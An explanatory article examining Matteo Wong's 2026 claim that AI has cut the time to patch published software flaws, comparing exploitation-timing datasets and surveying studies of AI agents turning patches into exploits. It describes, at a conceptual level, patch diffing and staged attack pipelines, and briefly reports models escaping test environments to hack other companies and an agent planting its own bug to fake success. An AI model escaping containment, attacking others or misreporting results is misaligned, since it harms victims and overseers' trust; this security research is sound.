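# "How long until AI hacks everything?": Matteo Wong's essay and the shrinking time to patch software

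## What did Matteo Wong's essay claim?

*How long until AI hacks everything?* is a November 2026 essay by Matteo Wong, who writes about artificial intelligence for The Atlantic. Wong argued that AI has cut the time organizations have to fix a newly published security flaw in their software from about a month to 24 hours, and that they could soon have as little as 30 minutes.

A security flaw, or *vulnerability*, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the mistake. A phone can usually install its patches overnight, but a hospital or a ministry may run hundreds of programs on thousands of machines, and somebody there has to decide when to install each patch. Wong's figures concern how long that person can safely wait.

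The 24-hour figure describes the present and the 30-minute figure is a forecast, so they need different evidence. The forecast is also the bigger drop, since going from 30 days to one day shortens the time by a factor of 30, and going from one day to half an hour shortens it by a factor of 48. With a month, an organization can test the patch on a spare machine and wait for a quiet weekend to install it. With a day, it needs people who are already on duty. Half an hour is less time than most organizations would need to get the right people on a call, so the response would have to be largely automatic.

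The essay came out in November 2026. On November 13, the number of vulnerabilities made public that year passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). *Bugmageddon?*, the survey that reported this count, found at least 25 names that journalists and experts had coined for the surge. It also pointed to outages that month at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others, which suggested that hurried patches were causing failures.

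### Wong's earlier articles

Wong had written about AI and hacking at least three times earlier in the year. On April 9, in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, Wong (2026) discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that its developer, Anthropic, did not release it to the public. Wong argued that a few AI companies have, or could soon have, the means to launch major cyberattacks and upend economies, while in theory nothing governs them except "their own morals and their investors".

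In *Assume You Will Be Hacked*, published in The Atlantic in June, Matteo Wong argued that AI has ended a long period of luck. Companies could ship code with little rigorous testing, he explained, because flaws were hard to find and skilled hackers were few. The newsletter NextDraft highlighted this passage in its item *Hacky Track*.

In the August article *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, Wong (2026) described how models from several developers had broken out of their test environments and some had then hacked other companies. Wong blamed a training method that rewards a model for reaching a solution by any means. Wong also quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who expected criminals and intelligence services to use swarms of such models within months, faster than IT staff could find and fix the flaws.

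Of these articles, the June one bears most directly on the November claim, because it already gave figures for the time to patch. It cited the ratings company Moody's, which found that attackers took more than 700 days to exploit a publicly known vulnerability in 2020 and 44 days in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the "about a month" at the start of the November essay. The hacking models of 2026 cannot explain most of the fall, which came before Mythos Preview existed. According to The Atlantic, 44 days was also already shorter than the average time security teams took to patch. On that account, the average team was patching too late even before the window shrank to a day, and the question is how much further behind it has fallen.

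### The life of a flaw

Following one flaw from beginning to end helps show what the figures measure. Frontdesk is an invented program that several thousand clinics use to let patients book appointments online. Years ago, one of its programmers forgot to make it check whether an appointment belongs to the patient asking to see it, so any patient who logs in can see other people's appointments. Nobody notices, and the clinics keep using the program.

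Then a security researcher notices the mistake. Publishing it at once would tell thieves about it before any clinic could repair it, so she writes privately to the company that makes Frontdesk. They agree on an *embargo*, which means both will keep the vulnerability secret until its patch is ready. The company spends the next 30 days writing the missing check and making sure that it does not break ordinary bookings. It also drafts an advisory, a short public notice of which versions are affected and how serious the problem is.

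Day 0 is the day the company releases the patch and the advisory. This is *disclosure*, when the vulnerability becomes public. The vulnerability now has a numbered entry in CVE, the catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so everyone can be sure they are talking about the same one. Security people call it an *n-day* because it is public and has a patch, which many systems have not yet installed.

On day 1, a thief has a working *exploit*, a method or program that uses the vulnerability to attack a system, and starts copying patient records from clinics. The security industry calls the time between disclosure and the first attacks the *patch window*, and for Frontdesk it is one day. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Coker (2026) reported that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec thinks the window is closing so quickly that organizations must move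 beyond patching.

The last stage is installation, which each clinic handles separately. One clinic lets Frontdesk update itself and has the patch within the hour. Another belongs to a hospital group that installs updates monthly, after a committee has approved them, and it gets the patch on day 20. Its *patching time*, the time it takes to install a patch after release, is 20 days. Arrangements like this are fairly common. In *Hours, not weeks (McKinsey & Company)*, Neely (2026) summarizes work by the consulting firm McKinsey and lists monthly patch cycles and weekly approval boards among the habits that the firm regards as sensible protection for systems that have to stay up. The hospital group could also have switched off online booking on day 0 and taken appointments by telephone until the patch was in. That would have been a *mitigation*, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without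 removing the vulnerability.

Suppose instead that a thief had found the missing check before the company finished its patch, and had begun copying records ten days before day 0. The flaw would then be a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that someone attacks before a patch is available. Researchers measure the *time to exploit* from disclosure (in some studies, from the release of the patch) to the first known attack. In this case, Frontdesk's time to exploit would be minus ten days. Negative values like this can greatly lower an average.

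### What a patch gives away

Disclosure helps the thief because a patch changes the code where the mistake was. Anyone who has the old and new versions of Frontdesk can compare them. If the only difference is a new line that checks whose appointment a patient has asked for, then the old version had no such check, and anyone who sends the right request to a clinic still running it can get that clinic's appointments. The thief can study those few lines and work out how to use them, rather than search a large program for an unknown mistake.

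The company has no good way around this. It cannot send a patch to several thousand clinics and keep it from thieves, who can be customers themselves or get a copy from one. A vaguer advisory would make it harder for clinics to judge whether to hurry, and thieves could still read the changed lines of code.

People have compared patches in this way for many years. It used to take skill and patience, which gave slow organizations some protection. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says AI "makes it cheaper to turn a patch diff or advisory into a working ...". (A diff is the list of differences between two versions.) *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), in a newsletter of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quotes his remark. Its title refers to the same change, since learning of a flaw was often easy for attackers and writing the exploit held them up.

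An attacker may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed the account of a programmer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about. The programmer set *AI agents* (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools) to work on it, and they found the exploit before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience with one flaw, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works. But if it often works, embargoes may not hold, because some people always know that something is coming, and embargoes have relied on a hint being useless without the details. Embargoes also fail for ordinary human reasons. In October 2026, one on a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, broke more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

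### Three meanings of "time to patch"

In the Frontdesk example, a capable attacker might have been able to build an exploit within an hour of the patch's release on day 0. The first attack that anyone noticed came on day 1. A regulator might have told clinics to install the patch within three days. An hour, a day and three days are all reasonable answers to how much time there was to patch, and headlines treat the three kinds of number as interchangeable.

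The Moody's figures in Wong's June article show how soon attacks are *seen*. So does McKinsey's statement, in Neely's summary, that the gap between disclosure of a critical vulnerability and active exploitation fell from roughly three weeks in 2025 to hours. Moody's has 44 days for 2025 where McKinsey has about three weeks, which suggests that much depends on which flaws one counts. These records also lag behind the attacks, because an attack is recorded only when somebody notices it, and a careful thief may go unnoticed for weeks.

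How soon an attack *could be built* is a question of capability, and researchers can test it in a laboratory without a victim. In *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, Blake (2026) reports that Microsoft puts the median time from a vulnerability's discovery to its weaponization at under 24 hours. Wong's figure is similar but has a different starting point. Microsoft's interval begins at discovery, which for Frontdesk was 30 days before disclosure, and ends when a working exploit exists, whether or not anyone uses it. Wong's 30 minutes also resembles a figure published in May, when the newsletter Edge Briefing AI relayed a report by the news site The Decoder that AI tools can turn published patches into working exploits in roughly 30 minutes. That interval does begin at the patch, but it also ends when the exploit exists. An attacker still has to find out who runs the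 software and have a reason to attack them.

Somebody has to decide how soon an organization ought to patch, weighing the danger of an attack against the danger that the patch breaks something. CISA, the US agency that oversees the security of civilian government networks, has made several such decisions. In June it responded to AI-driven attacks with new patching requirements, as Gibson and Laporte (2026) noted in *Patch Tuesday la AI*, an episode of their podcast Security Now! Another episode reported that CISA had given federal agencies "the weekend" to update their Cisco network devices. Companies also promise to patch within a set time, often 7 or 30 days, and Moses was referring to those promises in the passage that Ezra and Zhang quote. A short deadline shows that somebody in authority is worried, but not that attacks arrive that fast.

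For an n-day, the patch window should fall between the time it takes to build an exploit and the time until someone detects an attack. Attackers who start from the patch cannot attack before they have an exploit, and they may well attack before anyone notices. Laboratory results therefore tend to understate the window, while records of attacks tend to overstate it. Wong's claim that organizations have 24 hours most naturally means that attacks now typically arrive within a day of disclosure. An experiment in which an AI model builds an exploit in an afternoon would make that more plausible, but establishing it would require records of real attacks.

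### When patching is slower than the attack

A system is exposed from the moment attacks begin until the moment its patch is in. If the patch window is shorter than the patching time, the exposure is the difference between them:

exposure = patching time − patch window

If the window is longer than the patching time, there is no exposure. The hospital group took 20 days to install the Frontdesk patch and the window was one day, so its patient records were exposed for 19 days. The table shows the exposure for each of Wong's figures, counting a month as 30 days.

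| Patching time | Window of 30 days | Window of 24 hours | Window of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 15 days | 44 days | 44 days, 23½ hours |
| 20 days | none | 19 days | 19 days, 23½ hours |
| 12 hours | none | none | 11½ hours |
| 10 minutes | none | none | none |

Nearly all the harm to the hospital group comes from the window shrinking from a month to a day. The group used to have ten days to spare, and now it is exposed for 19. Shrinking the window further to 30 minutes would add less than a day of exposure, so an organization that takes weeks to patch has little reason to care whether Wong's forecast comes true. The forecast matters to organizations that patch quickly. One that installs every patch within 12 hours, which is extremely good, is safe from n-days as long as the window is 24 hours. With a 30-minute window, it would be exposed every time, and only systems that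 update themselves almost immediately would stay ahead.

The sum is crude, partly because an organization seldom has a single patching time. If the hospital group patches 90 of its 100 machines on the first day but forgets the other ten until day 20, it can truthfully report that "the typical machine was patched within a day," yet a thief can still use any of the ten for 19 days. An exposed organization also may not be broken into right away. The window closes when the first attack happens anywhere, and the first victim may be a clinic on another continent. How long the hospital group can avoid a break-in after that depends on how many targets attackers can work through at once.

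The formula also shows the limit of quick patching. In the zero-day version of the story, the window was minus ten days, so a clinic that patched after 20 days was exposed for 30 days, and one that patched as soon as the fix appeared was still exposed for ten.

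## Has the time to patch fallen from a month to 24 hours?

Published figures for how soon attackers used software flaws in 2025 range from minus seven to 120 days. One website puts the median at zero days and a security company puts it at 120, although both rely largely on the same records. The differences have more to do with which flaws people counted, when they started the clock and how they averaged the results than with what attackers did.

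### Ten invented flaws

Suppose attackers used ten flaws last year, with times to exploit of −60, −20, −3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 days. The mean is −3.3 days. The median is half a day, halfway between the fifth value (0) and the sixth (1). The slowest attack took a month. Journalists could correctly report from the same ten flaws that attacks now begin three days before disclosure on average, that the typical attack comes within 12 hours, or that attackers take up to a month.

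The mean is especially sensitive to the −60, a single long-running secret attack. The other nine flaws average three days after disclosure, but including the −60 moves the mean to three days before disclosure.

Somebody deciding when to install a patch needs the median for flaws first attacked after the day of disclosure, which was five days, ten times the overall median. Attackers had already started on five of the flaws by the day of disclosure, so no patching schedule could have guaranteed protection against those attacks. The first attacks on the other five, the n-days, came after 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 days. An organization that patched within 12 hours would have beaten all five attacks, and one that took a week would have beaten two.

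### Microsoft's 24 hours

The 24-hour median that Blake reported comes from Microsoft's Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. In a summary for security managers, Microsoft (2026) describes the interval as running from "discovery in the wild to weaponisation". Both terms are vague. Discovery in the wild could mean the day a researcher finds the flaw or the day somebody catches an attacker using it, when an exploit already exists. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, complained that security companies use "weaponization" for exploit code that works, code that works reliably on many kinds of system, and code that attackers have used.

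In the same summary, Microsoft gives a longer figure, "single-digit days", for the gap between disclosure and exploitation, which is the interval Wong's claim concerns. As evidence, it cites CISA's public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The agency added more than 110 flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, most within a week of disclosure.

Another count based on that catalogue gives a similar result. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for a flaw to enter the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The average time is therefore either five days or about a month, depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. Both figures measure the time until CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after the first attack.

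Microsoft's summary also gives two short times that have little to do with patch windows. The ransomware group Storm-1175 deployed its ransomware as little as 24 hours after exploiting a flaw, but that time is counted from the break-in. The first attempt to exploit a newly started container (a packaged program running on a server) typically comes after 5.3 hours, but attackers scan the internet constantly, and the flaws they try may be years old.

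### Minus seven days

In November 2026 the journalist Nicole Perlroth quoted a mean time to exploit of minus seven days. The figure is an estimate for 2025 from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Kutscher (2026) reported it in *M-Trends 2026* and took it to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Mandiant therefore counts the time from the patch's release.

Mandiant (2026) based the metrics in that annual report on its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Organizations tend to hire such a firm after a serious break-in, so its cases probably involve more spies and well-funded criminals, and therefore more zero-days, than attacks in general. Kutscher discusses the figure alongside espionage groups that target routers and VPN devices, which sit at the edge of a network and often lack monitoring that would reveal an intruder.

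The mean can be below zero even if organizations have plenty of time to patch other flaws. Google's analysts also looked at vulnerabilities that attackers exploited after disclosure. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, so the median time was more than a week. Gerlach does not date these figures, and they may well predate the hacking models of 2026. They are still the most direct answer Google has given to how long an organization can wait once a patch is out.

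### How the same records give zero and 120

Zero Day Clock is a website that plots the time to exploit for each year since 2018. Resilient Cyber reported that Sergej Epp, the security chief of the company Sysdig, built it. The general technology press soon covered its steep curve, for instance in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the clock starts when a flaw's CVE entry appears in the US government's vulnerability database and stops at the first recorded exploitation. Measured this way, the median time to exploit for 2025 is zero.

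VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, keeps one of the lists of attacked flaws that the site uses. Its study *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also counts from the publication of the CVE entry to the earliest evidence of an attack, but it gives a median of 120 days for 2025.

The two sources count 2025 flaws differently. VulnCheck counts flaws first seen under attack in 2025, however old they were. There were 884, and the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) include 111 that had been public for more than four years. Zero Day Clock counts flaws whose CVE number dates from 2025. By May 2026 it had 483 with a known attack.

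However, the two sources nearly agree on how many flaws attackers had used on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck found 256, which is 29% of 884. For Zero Day Clock, the share is 54% of 483, or about 261. The percentages differ because VulnCheck's total includes many old flaws, while Zero Day Clock's cannot include any.

Either way of sorting is legitimate, but Zero Day Clock's gives a fair picture of a year only after a long wait. Attackers have had eight years to exploit the flaws of 2018, but when the site published its May figures, they had had at most 16 months to exploit those of 2025. If somebody first exploits a 2025 flaw in 2028, that attack will lengthen the 2025 average, but the current figures can't include it. The site's median for 2018 is 771 days, longer than any 2025 flaw had existed. So the curve would have sloped downward even if attackers had behaved identically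 every year.

Gerlach, whose company sells security testing for software, concedes part of this. By August the site's mean for 2026 had reached −23 hours, and Gerlach argued that missing late attacks can pull a mean toward zero but cannot make it negative. That is wrong, because one missing attack can change the sign. Adding an eleventh flaw, which attackers first use after 400 days, to the ten invented ones makes the true mean about 33 days. Anyone who calculates the mean before that attack happens gets −3.3 days.

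The site discards the most extreme 5% of values at each end before it takes the mean. This limits the effect of outliers, but it doesn't account for attacks that haven't happened yet. The 2026 mean has also fluctuated, from 1.6 days in March to 2.4 days in May, when it was based on 44 flaws, and then to −23 hours. The flaws are too few, and have been tracked for too short a time, to support a claim about a new era.

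### After the first day

VulnCheck avoids most of this problem by counting each flaw when somebody first sees an attack on it. Its full spread of times is also more informative than any average.

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
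| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, and Garrity concluded that attackers appear to be exploiting vulnerabilities faster. But the share attacked within the first month rose only from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly attacked vulnerabilities were very old.

There is one sign here of the change that Wong described. Some flaws had not been attacked by the day they were published, so a prompt organization could have patched them in time. The share of these flaws attacked within a month rose from 13% in 2025 to 20% in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The other 80% of the 2026 group went more than a month without a known attack.

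Some of the increase may reflect a larger supply of new flaws rather than quicker attackers. The number of published CVEs rose 45% from one half-year to the next, which would lower the typical age of the flaws attackers used even if they were no faster. When Garrity grouped flaws by publication date instead, attackers had used about 200 from the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024.

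Attackers also keep using old flaws. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that 58% of the detections Microsoft examined for five leading CVEs involved a single flaw from 2020. An organization that didn't patch that flaw on the first day would still have gained a great deal by patching it in the second year.

### What the records leave out

All these averages cover only flaws that somebody attacked, and most published flaws are never attacked, as far as anyone knows. A median time to exploit of zero therefore does not mean that attackers exploit half of all new flaws at once. A clinic reading a new advisory cannot tell whether somebody will attack the flaw tomorrow, in three years or never.

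Better detection can also make attackers look faster. Suppose criminals begin using one flaw in 2018 and another in 2025, each three days after it was disclosed. In 2018 nobody notices until day 200. In 2025 a decoy server records the attack on day four. The measured time from disclosure to attack drops from 200 days to four, even though the criminals took three days in both cases.

Something like this has certainly happened, though nobody knows on what scale. CISA began its catalogue only in November 2021. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 118 organizations were the first to report an attack on some flaw in 2025. In October that year, VulnCheck began adding attacks on vulnerable machines that it runs as bait. Jericho, who has tracked vulnerabilities for decades, wrote that almost nobody kept such records in 2018. Zero Day Clock partly fills the gap with dates from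 a database of exploit code, so for some older flaws it may use the date an exploit appeared rather than the date someone first used it.

The starting date is also unreliable, because the count begins with the CVE entry, which can appear days or even years after a flaw becomes public. If the makers of Frontdesk had published their advisory on a Monday, thieves had attacked on Wednesday and the CVE entry had appeared on Friday, the records would show an attack two days *before* disclosure. The flaw would count as a zero-day even though the clinics had had two days to patch it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity acknowledged that the reality was more complex than the CVE date suggests.

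Jericho believes the errors are large. Zero Day Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database that records the actual date of disclosure, listed 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in faulting the free data. The objection about dates still holds, because anyone can compare the date a CVE entry appeared with the date of the vendor's own advisory.

Mandiant's series is less affected by late CVE entries because it counts from the patch. But its mean mixes zero-days with n-days, so it falls when attackers use more zero-days, even if they take just as long to exploit a published flaw. Replacing the slowest of the ten invented flaws with another zero-day at −20 lowers the mean from −3.3 to −8.3 days, even though the remaining n-days are exploited no sooner than before.

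### How much of the fall came before AI agents

The table gives yearly figures for checking the timing. It lists Mandiant's means, which Ezra and Zhang collected, beside Zero Day Clock's figures from May 2026. Some of Mandiant's means cover two years and overlap.

| Year | Mandiant, mean (days) | Zero Day Clock, median (days) | Zero Day Clock, trimmed mean (days) | Zero Day Clock, attacked by disclosure day |
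|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2019 | 63 | 485 | 613 | 22% |
| 2020 | 44 | 231 | 487 | 23% |
| 2021 | 44, then 32 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2022 | 32 | 68 | 263 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | −7 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, to May | – | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

More than nine-tenths of the fall in Mandiant's mean came before AI agents could have caused it. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 64 days of that fall had happened by 2024. Zero Day Clock's median was down to half a day by then. Microsoft dates the first campaign that AI helped to orchestrate to autumn 2025, the first fully autonomous attacks in laboratories to April–June 2026, and the first fully autonomous real-world attacks of growing complexity to July 2026.

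Chatbots existed by 2023, the year Mandiant's mean dropped from 32 days to five, and some attackers surely asked them for help with code. But Ezra and Zhang, who think AI has transformed the making of exploits, say attacks overtook patches before AI agents existed. They attribute this to professionals, mostly state groups and ransomware gangs, who were already attacking internet-facing equipment before its makers could ship a fix. Kutscher does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

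So AI may have contributed only to the last six days of the drop in Mandiant's figure and to the fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80. The VulnCheck change is the more interesting candidate because it includes the first half of 2026, but the surge in new CVEs could partly explain it. Microsoft reported that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity was still low, and that people still directed most of the complex break-ins it saw.

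This evidence doesn't rule out a larger effect from AI. Investigators usually recover the exploit but not the attacker's conversation with a model, so an exploit written quickly with AI looks much like the work of a skilled attacker. The VulnCheck and Microsoft figures also stop in June 2026, before the attacks of that autumn. If AI did sharply shorten the patch window in the second half of the year, most of the evidence will appear in studies published in 2027. For now, the claim that AI caused the fall to date is the weakest part of Wong's sentence.

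### Which month, and which 24 hours?

"About a month" fairly describes several averages, but they come from different years. Mandiant's mean was 32 days in 2021–22. Rapid7's mean was 28.5 days, much more recently. Moody's gave 44 days for 2025, the same as Mandiant's mean for 2020–21. A before-and-after comparison works only within one series, and none of these falls from a month to a day between 2025 and 2026.

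Only Zero Day Clock supports "24 hours" as the figure for a typical attacked flaw, and it is the series with the most serious problem of missing late attacks. VulnCheck's median is 80 days. Microsoft estimates the same interval at a single-digit number of days, and its estimate relies on CISA's catalogue, which favors flaws that matter to government networks. Among flaws first attacked after the patch is out, at most a minority are attacked within the first day in both Google's and VulnCheck's data.

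The 24-hour figure is much more reasonable as a planning assumption. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used nearly a quarter of the flaws in VulnCheck's count by the day the CVE entry appeared, and someone reading an advisory can't be sure whether a flaw is one of them. An organization with a serious flaw in an internet-facing machine would be unwise to count on having more than a day to patch it, and it may have less.

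But that danger is not new. VulnCheck's share of flaws attacked on or before the day they were published was 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Anyone who needed to patch within 24 hours in mid-2026 already needed to in 2024.

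## How does AI turn a published flaw into an attack, and could it take 30 minutes?

Wong's 30 minutes is a forecast, so records of past attacks cannot settle whether it is right. Another way to judge it is to look at how long an AI agent needs for each stage of an attack. Researchers have timed the middle stages, which are working out what a patch fixed and building an exploit from it. Agents already finish these stages in 10 to 20 minutes when the flaw is easy, but they take hours on hard flaws and fail more often than not.

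### The stages of an attack

To attack the clinics that use Frontdesk, a thief first has to notice that there is a patch. Skilled attackers used to follow mailing lists and vendors' advisories themselves, which they couldn't do around the clock, but an ordinary program can check for updates every minute. AI helps with the next step, deciding whether a change is worth studying. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) reports that developers make more than 200 changes a day to Linux, the system underneath Android phones. Having a language model read them all would be slow and expensive, so the paper's experimental system first discards changes to parts of Linux that a phone app cannot reach, though any such filter could also discard a change that matters.

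Attackers who watch the code instead of the advisories get a head start, because open-source projects usually fix flaws in public. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVE entries that link to a public fix. In 97.1% of cases the fix appeared before the entry, by a median of 18 days. Some of this gap comes from delays in assigning CVE numbers. In August 2026 the maintainer of rclone, an open-source program for copying files, said that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign one (reported in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

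Next, the thief compares the old code with the new and infers the mistake. For Frontdesk this takes a minute, since the patch adds one line. Real patches can be far messier. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 flaws from widely used programs, and the median fix came with about 1,000 changed lines. Many companies also ship only the compiled program, which lacks the names and comments that help a reader. Specialists could spend days or weeks on such a comparison. Agents are now good at it, and the best one in that experiment triggered 88 of the 100 flaws. Another agent failed on one flaw because it kept studying code that no ordinary input could reach.

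Setting off the flaw in Frontdesk is nearly enough for an attack, because the request that does it also returns somebody's appointments. But many flaws corrupt a program's memory, and setting one off may only crash the program. The attacker then has to turn the crash into control of the machine, which used to be the specialist's slowest work. An agent does this by writing an attempt, running it on a test copy, reading the errors and trying again.

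The AI may never get past crashing the program, or it may wrongly report success. Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet ran into the second problem in August 2025. One of their agents put its own bug into the test program and then "exploited" it, as they describe in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* on the blog valmarelox. They caught such cases by running every exploit against the patched version too. If an exploit still worked there, it was not using the flaw that the patch had removed.

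An attacker also needs to find victims. Skilled attackers scan the internet for machines that run the affected software, or buy a list from a service that scans continuously. An AI agent can query the same service. But the list may not show which version a machine runs, and it omits machines inside private networks. No such list exists for some attacks, such as the phone exploits in *Aftershock*, which work only after the victim has installed a malicious app.

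Launching the attack was the easiest stage to speed up with software, and that happened long before AI. A person writes a script that runs through the list of targets. Agents can also adjust after each failure, though every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) timed only how long it took to develop exploits. They noted that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time.

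Attackers have begun to join the stages together. In November 2026, Google reported an AI framework that turned patches into exploits without human help, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) says Google's analysts found the framework on an attacker's exposed server. It watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code, wrote an exploit and launched it. Faisal put the time this leaves for patching at hours, not minutes.

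### Easy flaws in 10 to 20 minutes

The idea of automating this work is older than language models. In 2008 David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng published *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*. Song also worked on *CyberBinGym*, which tested the same idea 18 years later with general-purpose AI agents.

Language models made the method much less specialized. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 a set of published flaws that users had not yet patched. It exploited 87% of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none.

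Weiss and Khayet built a system that read an advisory and a patch, built a small vulnerable application, and wrote an exploit to use against it. They reported that a run took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about a dollar. They had ten working exploits when they published, but they didn't say how many flaws the system had failed on, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The flaws were also in open-source packages, where the agent can read all the code.

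A month later, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) described CVE-Genie, a system that starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software and writes both an exploit and a program that checks it. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, with up to three tries at each. In smaller trial runs, successful attempts took 18 minutes on average and 45 at most, and the team then set 45 minutes as the limit. By comparison, an earlier group of experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, or about ten hours each.

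CVE-Genie often failed before it could attack anything. In one trial it installed the vulnerable software for only 32 of 60 flaws, because installation guides were wrong or incomplete. An attacker can sometimes skip this step by testing on a victim's machine, but this risks setting off an alarm. CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in programming libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs.

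Ullah and colleagues tested how well CVE-Genie works with less information, using 15 flaws it could reliably reproduce. It reproduced ten without the patch, and nine with only the short description in the CVE entry. These were deliberately easy cases, but they suggest that a vendor who hides the patch and publishes one sentence about the flaw may still give attackers enough information to exploit it.

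Newer models need less help. Tran and colleagues tested 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, giving the models only the fix and the surrounding code. With plain instructions, GPT-4o-mini produced an input that triggered the flaw in 19.5% of cases, and the newer Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 77.9%. The team's method, which learns from failed attempts, raised the newer model's rate to 85.3%, a much smaller gain than the one from changing models. Every version of the system cost an average of 25 cents or less per flaw.

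### Hard flaws in hours

Web browsers, operating systems and phones have layers of protection that a JavaScript package lacks. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Each model got the changed code and both versions of the program, but no internet access, and had three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and turned eight into working exploits. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, produced its first crash in eight minutes, according to SecurityWeek, but built only two exploits.

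Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour and the eighth took about 12 hours. The one-hour figure is a best case because it comes from the easiest of the 18 flaws and adds the model's fastest crash time to its fastest exploit time. The researchers also ran the component outside the browser, so the agent did not have to get past the browser's other defenses.

Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to a real attack in October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it outside its developer's control. The model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A visitor would only have to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The computing cost about $1,000.

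Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each would let someone who already has a limited account on a machine take it over completely. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes, and took full control with eight. The 31 minutes don't include translating the compiled programs into readable code, which the researchers had done beforehand and which took about two hours for the whole set. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, so a manager who uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait should probably trust them less.

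In *CyberBinGym*, too, the agents worked from compiled programs. GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of the 100 flaws, Claude Opus 5 exploited six and Kimi K3 none, although each model triggered most of the flaws. GPT-5.6 spent an average of 2.1 hours and $28 on each flaw, including those it failed to exploit, or nearly 11 hours and $141 per working exploit.

Shehada and Qian gave their system the hardest task, which was to turn each of 152 Linux flaws into an Android app that takes over a phone with its normal protections on. The system triggered 38 of the flaws from an ordinary app and produced 17 working exploits.

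| Experiment | Flaws tried | Succeeded | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, JavaScript packages | 190 | 85% | – | up to $0.25 per flaw |
| Ullah and colleagues, open-source software | 841 | 51% | 18 minutes, average success in trial runs | $2.77 per flaw |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox component | 18 | 44% | just under 1 hour for the first, about 12 for all eight | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | 38% | – | about $2,000 per exploit |
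| Wijayadi and colleagues, compiled programs | 100 | 20% | 2.1 hours, average attempt | $28 per flaw |
| Shehada and Qian, Android phones | 152 | 11% | 14.3 hours, median success | $321 per exploit |

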